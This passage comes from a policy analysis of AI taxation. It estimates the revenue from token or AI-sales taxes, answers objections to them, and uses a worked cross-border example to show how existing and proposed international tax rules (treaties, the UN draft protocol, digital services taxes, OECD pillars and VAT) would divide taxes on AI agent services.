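| Open model on a firm's own chips | Nobody independent reports it | No sale to tax | Very little |
| Provider's own agents | Applies if the law covers them | No sale to tax | Count tokens if the provider rents its chips |

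For open models on private machines, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. The register could reveal a large bank's servers but not a small firm running a modest model on ordinary computers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that owns both the model and the data centre, but the cloud check is also weaker in that case because the company would be auditing itself.

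Much of this machinery may be unnecessary, because the proposed tax is a percentage of what the provider bills for tokens. At a 10 percent rate, a provider that bills $1 million owes $100,000, however many tokens it processed. The tax office needs to verify sales, which it already does for other taxes, and it can check them against the fees that business customers deduct. Token audits are essential only for a fixed charge per token, or for use that nobody pays for.

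### How much it would raise

Korinek and McKelvey put American AI services at $164 billion in 2025, but that figure includes free use, so providers' sales are probably lower. A tax on current subscriptions would have a narrower base. OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers worldwide in December 2026. If each paid $20 a month, the total would be more than $24 billion a year.

Federal revenue is roughly $5 trillion a year, and payroll taxes supply about 36 percent of it, or $1.8 trillion. These estimates assume that nobody changes their behaviour:

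| Rate | Tax on $164 billion | Share of payroll tax receipts | Tax on $24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.3 billion | 0.2% | $0.5 billion |
| 3% | $4.9 billion | 0.3% | $0.7 billion |
| 10% | $16.4 billion | 0.9% | $2.4 billion |

A 3 percent tax on the larger base would raise about as much in a year as payroll taxes do in a day. A ministry can update the estimate from companies' reported sales. Each additional $10 billion in sales would yield $300 million at 3 percent and $1 billion at 10 percent.

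Actual receipts would be lower. If a 10 percent tax led customers to buy 10 percent less, it would raise $14.8 billion instead of $16.4 billion. Companies would also deduct the tax from their taxable profits. If all of them were profitable and paid the 21 percent federal rate, corporate tax receipts would fall by $3.1 billion, leaving a net gain of $11.7 billion.

Casar wants to use the money for jobs in areas such as child care and housing. At $60,000 a year per job, $4.9 billion would pay for about 82,000 jobs. One percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and employing them all would cost $102 billion, or 62 percent of the $164 billion base. The higher rates and growing AI sales would narrow this gap, but both would have to rise a great deal to close it.

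Cuban expects to raise $10 billion a year to reduce federal debt, according to TodayOnChain's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. Even at the full 50 cents per million tokens, raising that much would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year. At $1 per million, the average price of prompt tokens in the OpenRouter data for 2025, customers would pay $20 billion for those tokens and another $10 billion in tax. A 50 percent tax would surely reduce use, and customers could easily avoid it by switching to open models, which Cuban would exempt.

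Axios suggested that Amodei's tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI develops as he expects. Raising $1 trillion in one year at 3 percent would require $33 trillion of sales, more than American GDP in 2025. Raising it over ten years would require $3.3 trillion of sales a year, about 20 times the 2025 estimate.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that a token tax would slow innovation. The size of the effect depends on the tax rate and on how fast prices are falling. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index fell about 40 percent a year. At that pace, a fully passed-on 3 percent tax would cancel about three weeks of price declines, and a 10 percent tax about ten weeks. But the same index did not fall in the first half of 2026, and when prices are flat, no decline offsets the tax customers pay.

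Irwin and colleagues would reduce the harm by setting thresholds and delaying the tax until AI has transformed economic growth. This would also answer the related objection that cheap AI spreads its benefits by encouraging people to use more of it. Weinberg prefers to start collecting now and keep the money in a protected fund for displaced workers, because nobody yet knows what help they will need. A low starting rate with an automatic trigger, as in Casar's bill, is a compromise between the two.

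The objection that companies will relocate is much stronger against a compute tax than against a sales tax. An operator can avoid a tax on chips in the United States by building in another country. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms move to places with lower marginal tax rates, but moving a head office doesn't help a provider that owes tax wherever its customers are. Collecting the tax from a foreign provider with no local office is a separate difficulty. Friedman argues that a tax on American providers alone would act as a subsidy for foreign ones.

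Economists also object to taxing what firms use in production, for the reasons in the previous section. Tax Foundation analysts, in a commentary for Fortune (2026), prefer broad bases that don't penalise investment. Casar replies that AI use should grow along with unemployment, whereas a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI. However, Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* points out that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes complements them. Suppose one firm spends $60,000 on agents and dismisses eight clerks, while another spends the same and keeps all its staff to prepare more returns. At 3 percent, each pays $1,800 in tax. That is too little to change the first firm's decision, which raised its surplus by $260,000, and it penalises the second firm, which dismissed nobody.

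Irwin and colleagues accept that audits and an independent commission to set norms would be expensive, but argue that the cost is small compared with the revenue governments could lose to automation. The cost should instead be compared with the revenue the tax itself would raise. A percentage tax on AI sales could use the forms, inspectors and payment systems that governments already have for sales taxes or VAT. A government could start with that tax and add token counts only if free or internal use became large enough to matter.

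## Dividing taxing rights between jurisdictions

In a hypothetical sale, a French firm pays a US provider $1 million a year for AI agents that deal with the firm's customers in Brazil. The provider's Irish subsidiary owns the rights to the model, and its Norwegian subsidiary runs the model in a data centre. All five countries are connected to the sale, but under current rules France and Brazil collect no tax on the provider's profit.

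### How the present rules divide the profit

A country can tax the profits of companies resident there. Under most tax treaties, it can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or other fixed place of business. The US provider has no office or staff in France or Brazil.

Transfer prices, which companies in the same group charge each other, then split the profit among the other three countries. Suppose the US company pays the Irish subsidiary $500,000 for the right to sell the model's services and the Norwegian one $220,000 for computing. The table below uses real tax rates but leaves out US state taxes and US tax on foreign subsidiaries' profits.

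| | Revenue | Costs, including payments within the group | Profit | Tax rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | $1,000,000 | $920,000 | $80,000 | 21% | $16,800 |
| Irish subsidiary | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | 15% | $45,000 |
| Norwegian subsidiary | $220,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | 22% | $4,400 |
| Group | | | $400,000 | | $66,200 |

Transfer prices should match what unrelated companies would have agreed. This is fairly easy to check for computing, because cloud companies publish prices, but much harder for the licence, because providers rarely sell unrelated companies the rights to their best model. If the US tax authority decided that the licence was worth only $400,000, US tax would rise by $21,000. Irish tax would fall by $15,000 if Ireland accepted the new price; otherwise, both countries would tax the same $100,000.

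The OECD's simplified pricing rule, Amount B, won't help divide taxing rights over the output of AI agents. OECD's *Cross-border and international tax* describes it as a rule for certain marketing and distribution activities, and it covers only physical goods.

France also lets the firm deduct the $1 million, as the firm would have deducted wages. At a 25 percent rate, this deduction reduces the firm's tax by $250,000.

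### Can a server or an agent be a permanent establishment?

If the US company ran its own servers in Norway instead of using a subsidiary, the servers could count as a permanent establishment. The OECD's commentary on its model treaty treats a server as a possible place of business because it is a physical object in a particular location, unlike a website, which is only software and data. A server counts if the company owns or leases it, operates it there for long enough, and uses it for a core part of the business, even if nobody works there. Running agents is the US company's core business, so its own servers would probably qualify. Renting capacity from a cloud company normally wouldn't create a permanent establishment, because the servers are not at the US company's disposal.

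Norway might gain very little from this. Tax authorities assign profit to a permanent establishment largely according to people's work and decisions, so an unstaffed server hall might be assigned about the same $20,000 as the subsidiary.

A company can also have a permanent establishment through someone who regularly concludes contracts for it or plays the main part in getting them signed. The provider's AI sales agent would be doing this if it negotiated the contract with the French firm, but the model treaty requires a "person", meaning an individual, a company or another body of persons. The OECD commentary says a website is not a person for this purpose, and the same reasoning should apply to an AI agent. Countries could change the definition, but would then have to decide where an agent acts when its chips are in Norway and its customer is in Paris.

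Replacing people with agents can even remove a permanent establishment. The UN's model treaty gives the customer's country more taxing rights than the OECD's does. *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, from the tax and development research centre ICTD, explains that under the UN model a foreign company has a permanent establishment if its employees or other personnel provide services in the country for six months or longer in a year. A consultancy that sends ten people for eight months therefore owes profit tax there. If it replaces them with agents running abroad, it has no personnel in the country and may owe nothing.

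### Service fees and royalties

A country can also tax the payment instead of the profit. The customer withholds a percentage of the fee and sends it to the tax office, so the country can collect the tax even if the provider has no local presence. The tax a treaty allows depends on how it classifies the payment.

Under the OECD commentary, a payment for software is a royalty if the buyer gets the right to exploit the copyright, for example by copying and distributing the program. A payment only to use the program is ordinary business income. The French firm receives answers and completed orders, so it is paying for a service. The $500,000 licence fee looks more like a royalty, because the US company uses its rights to the model to sell to others.

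Neither classification gives France a right to tax, because its treaty with the United States bars it from taxing service profits without a permanent establishment and from withholding tax on royalties. Brazil has no income tax treaty with the United States and already withholds tax from many service fees paid abroad, but in this case nobody in Brazil pays the US provider, so there is no fee to withhold from.

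### The UN's draft protocol

Negotiators at the United Nations are working on a tax convention that would give customers' countries more taxing rights, with a separate protocol on cross-border services. A draft of the protocol, released on 20 July 2026, would let countries tax "automated digital services", which need little human involvement from the provider. Examples include cloud computing, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). Most AI agents would probably also qualify as automated digital services.

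The draft leaves the maximum withholding rates blank. Latif (2026), in *Submission Related to Workstream 1*, proposes caps of 5 percent for automated digital services and 12 percent for professional services. At these rates, the French firm would withhold up to $50,000 from its payment for agents, but up to $120,000 if it bought the same work from human professionals abroad. This would give firms a tax reason to choose the agents, at least where the provider couldn't fully offset the tax at home.

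Like the receipts tax proposed for data centres, withholding tax takes a larger share of profit from companies with low margins. In the example, the $50,000 tax is 12.5 percent of the group's $400,000 profit, but a provider that made only $20,000 on the sale would owe two and a half times its profit. *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol on the Taxation of Income* (2026), from the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association, makes this objection and cites an Oxford Economics study of a similar tax. The study found that losses from reduced trade and investment would fully offset developing countries' revenue. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, commissioned the study, so governments should want their own estimates before relying on it.

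The draft would let a provider choose tax on profit instead, based on a "reasonable allocation" to the customer's country. The UN model treaty has a more precise formula:

Taxable profit = 30% × local revenue × the company's profit margin

This gives 0.30 × $1,000,000 × 0.40 = $120,000. At 25 percent, France would collect $30,000, and the provider would prefer this to 5 percent withholding unless its margin exceeded two thirds. The definition of "reasonable allocation" matters as much as the rate, and both are missing. If the term meant all the profit from the sale, the tax would be $100,000, and the provider would choose withholding.

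ICTD also identifies a loophole in the draft. If a provider places a few employees in a country, that country may be able to tax only the income attributable to them. For example, if two engineers in Paris accounted for $20,000 of profit, the French tax could fall to $5,000.

### Two claims on one payment

The draft lists several places where income from a digital service can arise, including where the consumer lives, where end users are and where user data comes from. France could claim the $1 million because the French firm is the consumer, and Brazil could claim it because the end users are there. At 5 percent each, they would together take $100,000. If agents counted as general services instead, Norway might also have a claim because the work is done there. ICTD doubts that the order of the tests in the draft would prevent overlapping claims. The National Foreign Trade Council adds that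 providers often won't know where the end users are.

The provider's home country is supposed to relieve double taxation by subtracting the foreign tax from its own. In the example, US tax on the sale is only $16,800, so a full credit would offset only that much of France's $50,000 tax, and the other $33,200 would be an extra cost. The draft doesn't let companies carry unused credits into later years.

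The United States has left the negotiations, so the protocol may not affect this sale. The draft doesn't yet specify how the protocol would interact with existing treaties, which ICTD says cover about 81 percent of cross-border services by value, but only 11 percent for low-income countries. These countries can often tax service fees as they like today, so signing would mean accepting a cap on their rates in return for a better chance that the provider's home country credits the tax.

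G24 (2026), a group of developing countries, argues that the provider's and the customer's countries both have legitimate claims to tax. According to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations*, European and African delegates had each proposed a version of the protocol, but neither version gathered enough support. Negotiators released a revised draft of the main convention on 16 November, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. They are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and plan three more sessions before sending final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027 (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*).

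### What happened with digital services taxes

The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) explains that digital companies could earn large profits from users in a country where they paid little or no profit tax. France, the UK and others responded with digital services taxes (DSTs) on revenue from local users, without waiting for an international agreement.

The UK's digital services tax began in April 2020. It charges 2 percent on revenue from social media, search engines and online marketplaces, and applies to groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and £25 million from UK users. France has charged 3 percent since 2019, with thresholds of €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France.

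HM Treasury's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) gives the receipts up to 2024–25. The last figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026).

| Financial year | UK receipts |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £380 million |
| 2022–23 | £576 million |
| 2023–24 | £678 million |
| 2024–25 | £808 million |
| 2025–26 | £944 million |

The first of these figures was almost 40 percent above the original forecast. Setting up the tax cost £6.3 million, and HM Treasury reports no avoidance or fraud. Only 32 companies paid in 2025–26, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026). The UK experience is good evidence that a government can collect a tax on sales from a few large foreign companies.

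It is less clear who bore the tax. HM Treasury acknowledges that some companies passed on part of the cost. In 2020, Google added 2 percent to bills for advertisements shown in the UK, and Amazon raised its UK seller fees by 2 percent. Online advertising kept growing, as HM Treasury points out, but it probably would have grown without the tax too, so the growth is weak evidence of who paid.

CCIA (2026), a technology lobby group, puts French receipts for 2024 at $866 million. It says the UK's receipts of £944 million were nearly 10 percent higher, but it appears to have compared pounds with dollars. At the exchange rate it uses, UK receipts were about 50 percent higher.

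The American government considers these taxes discriminatory because most of the large payers are American. In 2021 it found that the UK tax justified trade retaliation. Canada planned a 3 percent tax, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later. The timing leaves little doubt that US pressure contributed to the withdrawal. CCIA, which lobbies against DSTs, says that US opposition also contributed to India, Pakistan and New Zealand abandoning theirs, though those countries may have had other reasons too.

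The UK has kept its digital services tax despite similar threats. *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reports an official forecast that receipts will keep rising. EU leaders are considering a 3 percent tax on digital services to help finance the bloc's next long-term budget.

### Do DSTs cover AI?

The French firm's purchase falls outside both taxes. The UK tax could apply to an AI service only if the service were a search engine, a social media service or a marketplace. The law doesn't define a search engine, so *DST16200*, part of the manual of the UK tax authority (HMRC), uses the ordinary meaning, which is a service whose core purpose is to let users search for webpages or information across the internet. An AI search site would probably qualify. An agent that processes orders, or a general assistant that sometimes looks things up, probably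 wouldn't, and neither would token sales to software developers.

According to HMRC's *DST12200*, a company has to test each online service separately, so it can't avoid the tax on its search engine by also selling a chatbot. When a website displays results from another company's search technology, HMRC's *DST16600* normally treats that other company as the search provider. By that reasoning, when a chatbot sends queries to an outside search engine, the fee the search company charges might be taxable even if the chatbot's subscriptions aren't.

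The French tax covers platforms that connect users with one another, and targeted advertising, including the sale of user data for advertising. It excludes platforms that mainly supply digital content. Ordinary AI subscriptions and token sales fall outside the tax, but advertising inside a chatbot could be covered.

If France extended its tax to AI, the sale would raise $30,000. The UK's version also has an alternative charge for companies with low margins, equal to 80 percent of the operating margin on the taxed activity. A provider with a 1 percent margin would owe 0.8 percent of its revenue, and one that lost money would owe nothing. France's tax has no such relief, so AI companies that aren't yet profitable would still owe it.

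### Pillar One and the minimum tax

Countries negotiating through the OECD agreed on a two-part reform in 2021. The first part, Pillar One, would have given customers' countries a share of the largest companies' profits, called Amount A. In return, those countries would have dropped their digital services taxes (DSTs). According to the Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement*, Amount A would apply to companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10 percent, and would divide a quarter of the profit above that margin among their customers' countries.

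If the provider met these thresholds and earned 40 percent on all its sales, the calculation for the French firm's purchase would be:

25% × (40% − 10%) × $1,000,000 = $75,000

France would collect $18,750 at its own tax rate if it counted as the market. A provider that loses money, as several leading AI companies do, would owe nothing under Amount A.

Countries missed their June 2024 deadline for a final treaty. In March 2026, a US Treasury official said that Pillar One was not the framework for new talks, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Governments have gone back to discussing the problem itself. Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) reports that the G7 countries hoped for a "shared understanding" of the challenges by the end of 2026. By the end of October, participating countries had asked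 the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. An agreement on dividing AI profits therefore seems unlikely soon.

Pillar Two, a 15 percent minimum tax on groups with more than €750 million in revenue, is in force in many countries. Ireland's normal rate is 12.5 percent, so the minimum adds $7,500 to the Irish tax on the example's $300,000 of profit, ignoring an allowance for staff and equipment. Ireland collects the extra tax, and France and Brazil gain nothing.

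The original rules also let other countries collect the missing tax if a subsidiary's own country didn't, but a package from around the start of 2026 largely exempts groups with American parents from this provision. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) says that domestic top-up taxes, like Ireland's, remain a primary mechanism. If the provider moved its model rights to a country with neither a profit tax nor a top-up tax, Ireland would lose $45,000 and France could not collect it instead. Only the American tax on foreign subsidiaries' profits would still apply.

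### VAT on imported AI services

VAT already applies to AI services from abroad. When a business buys them, most VAT systems tax the service in the customer's country and require the customer to report the tax, a procedure called the reverse charge. At France's 20 percent rate, the French firm declares $200,000 of VAT on the agents and normally deducts the same amount, so France collects no net VAT from the purchase.

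The tax falls on the final sale instead. The French firm exports its service, so France charges no VAT, and Brazil can tax what the Brazilian customers pay. If Brazil charged 20 percent, the $1 million of that price attributable to agents would yield $200,000. Brazil would have to require the firm to register, or collect the tax through banks or payment platforms.

A household that subscribes directly to a foreign chatbot can't use the reverse charge, so the provider has to register and charge VAT at the rate in the customer's country. A French household pays $4 in VAT on a subscription priced at $20 before tax. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, quoted by Bloomberg Government, would extend VAT to digital services it doesn't yet cover instead of creating an AI tax.

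VAT discourages some users from replacing staff with AI agents. A French hospital mostly provides services exempt from VAT, so it can't deduct the tax on its purchases. If it pays $60,000 for agents, it also pays $12,000 of VAT that it can't recover, whereas its employees' wages carry no VAT.

### Dividing profit by formula

The Tax Justice Network (2025), a campaign group, wants countries to treat a multinational as a single company and divide its profit by formula. Licence fees between subsidiaries would then no longer affect how that profit is divided. In August 2026, the group asked UN negotiators to do more work on this approach in its *Submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026).

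A formula based on the buyer's location would assign all $400,000 of profit to France, while one based on the end users' location would assign it all to Brazil. A formula that also counted staff and equipment would leave some of it in the United States and Norway. All the countries would have to use the same formula, because if France used the buyer's location and Brazil used the end users', they would together tax $800,000 of profit from a sale that earned $400,000.

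The table shows the total tax from the sale in each country when each option applies on its own. It assumes that the provider can deduct a DST from its US profit but cannot credit it against its US tax, and that Ireland gives up the profit that Amount A moves.

| | United States | Ireland | Norway | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present profit taxes | $16,800 | $45,000 | $4,400 | $0 | $0 |
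| 5% French withholding, with US credit | $0 | $45,000 | $4,400 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 3% French DST extended to AI | $10,500 | $45,000 | $4,400 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Amount A, with France as the market | $16,800 | $33,750 | $4,400 | $18,750 | $0 |
| Formula based on buyers | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Formula based on end users | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $136,000 |
| Present profit taxes plus 20% VAT in Brazil | $16,800 | $45,000 | $4,400 | $0 | $200,000 |

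### How US states assign AI sales

American states already divide corporate profits by formula, and most now base the formula mainly on sales. They differ on where the sale of a service takes place. Many assign it to the state where the customer receives the benefit, while some still assign it to the state where the provider does most of the work.

Suppose a firm based in Illinois buys $1 million of agents, and 40 percent of the employees who use them are in California and the rest are in Illinois. If both states counted sales where the benefit arises, Illinois would count $600,000 and California $400,000. If Illinois instead used the billing address, it would count the full $1 million, and the two states' total would be $1.4 million. If Illinois counted only services performed within its borders and the provider did its work in Oregon, Illinois would count nothing.

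Sales taxes vary even more. Texas taxes 80 percent of a data-processing charge, while California has generally not taxed software that customers use remotely. A state that taxes cloud services also has to decide whether an agent is software, data processing or a professional service, because many states exempt professional services. Unlike VAT, sales taxes usually give businesses no credit for tax on the services they buy, so a Texas bookkeeper could pay tax on agents that a Californian competitor buys tax-free. Ramzanali notes that some state and local powers to tax AI are contested, and that some cities would need their state's permission.

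### Do token taxes capture value where AI is used?

Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax benefits countries without AI companies because it applies where the provider bills the user, not where the model runs. This is right for a Brazilian household that subscribes directly to a foreign chatbot. Brazil could tax the subscription even if the chips were in Norway and the rights to the model were held in Ireland.

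The argument is much weaker when a business in another country stands between the provider and the final customer. The table applies a 10 percent token tax to the $1 million sale.

| How countries assign the tax | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| By billing address, with business purchases exempt | $0 | $0 |
| By billing address, with no exemption | $100,000 | $0 |
| By location of end customers | $0 | $100,000 |
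| France by billing address, Brazil by end customers | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| France refunds the tax on exports, Brazil taxes imports | $0 | $100,000 |

The first row shows what Irwin and colleagues propose. The French firm owes nothing, and its Brazilian customers never buy tokens, so neither country collects anything. Without the exemption, France collects the tax. A large French firm could also have an affiliate in a country without a token tax buy the agents and then bill the French firm internally for "customer support".

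The rule in the last row copies VAT but would be harder to run. VAT applies to the whole price, so Brazil only needs to know what its residents paid. For a token tax, Brazil would also need to know how much of the French firm's price came from AI. The UK's DST offers a rougher solution, which is to halve the charge on a marketplace transaction when the other party is in a country with a similar tax. If France and Brazil both did this, they would collect $50,000 each.

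A token tax could also provoke the same trade threats as DSTs, because most of the largest providers are American. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, and cite the EU's success in passing privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. A joint tax would be harder for the United States to defeat than Canada's DST was, but the EU has not yet adopted even a DST.

The UN protocol could also limit token taxes in countries that sign it. The draft covers DSTs and excise taxes as well as income taxes, and many governments supported including DSTs, according to Pinner (2026), in *Gov'ts Back UN Treaty's Services Protocol Covering DSTs*. The draft excludes VAT and other general consumption taxes, but a special tax on tokens might not qualify for that exclusion. If negotiators adopted a 5 percent cap and it applied to token taxes, a country with a 10 percent token tax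 would have to halve it for providers that the protocol covers.
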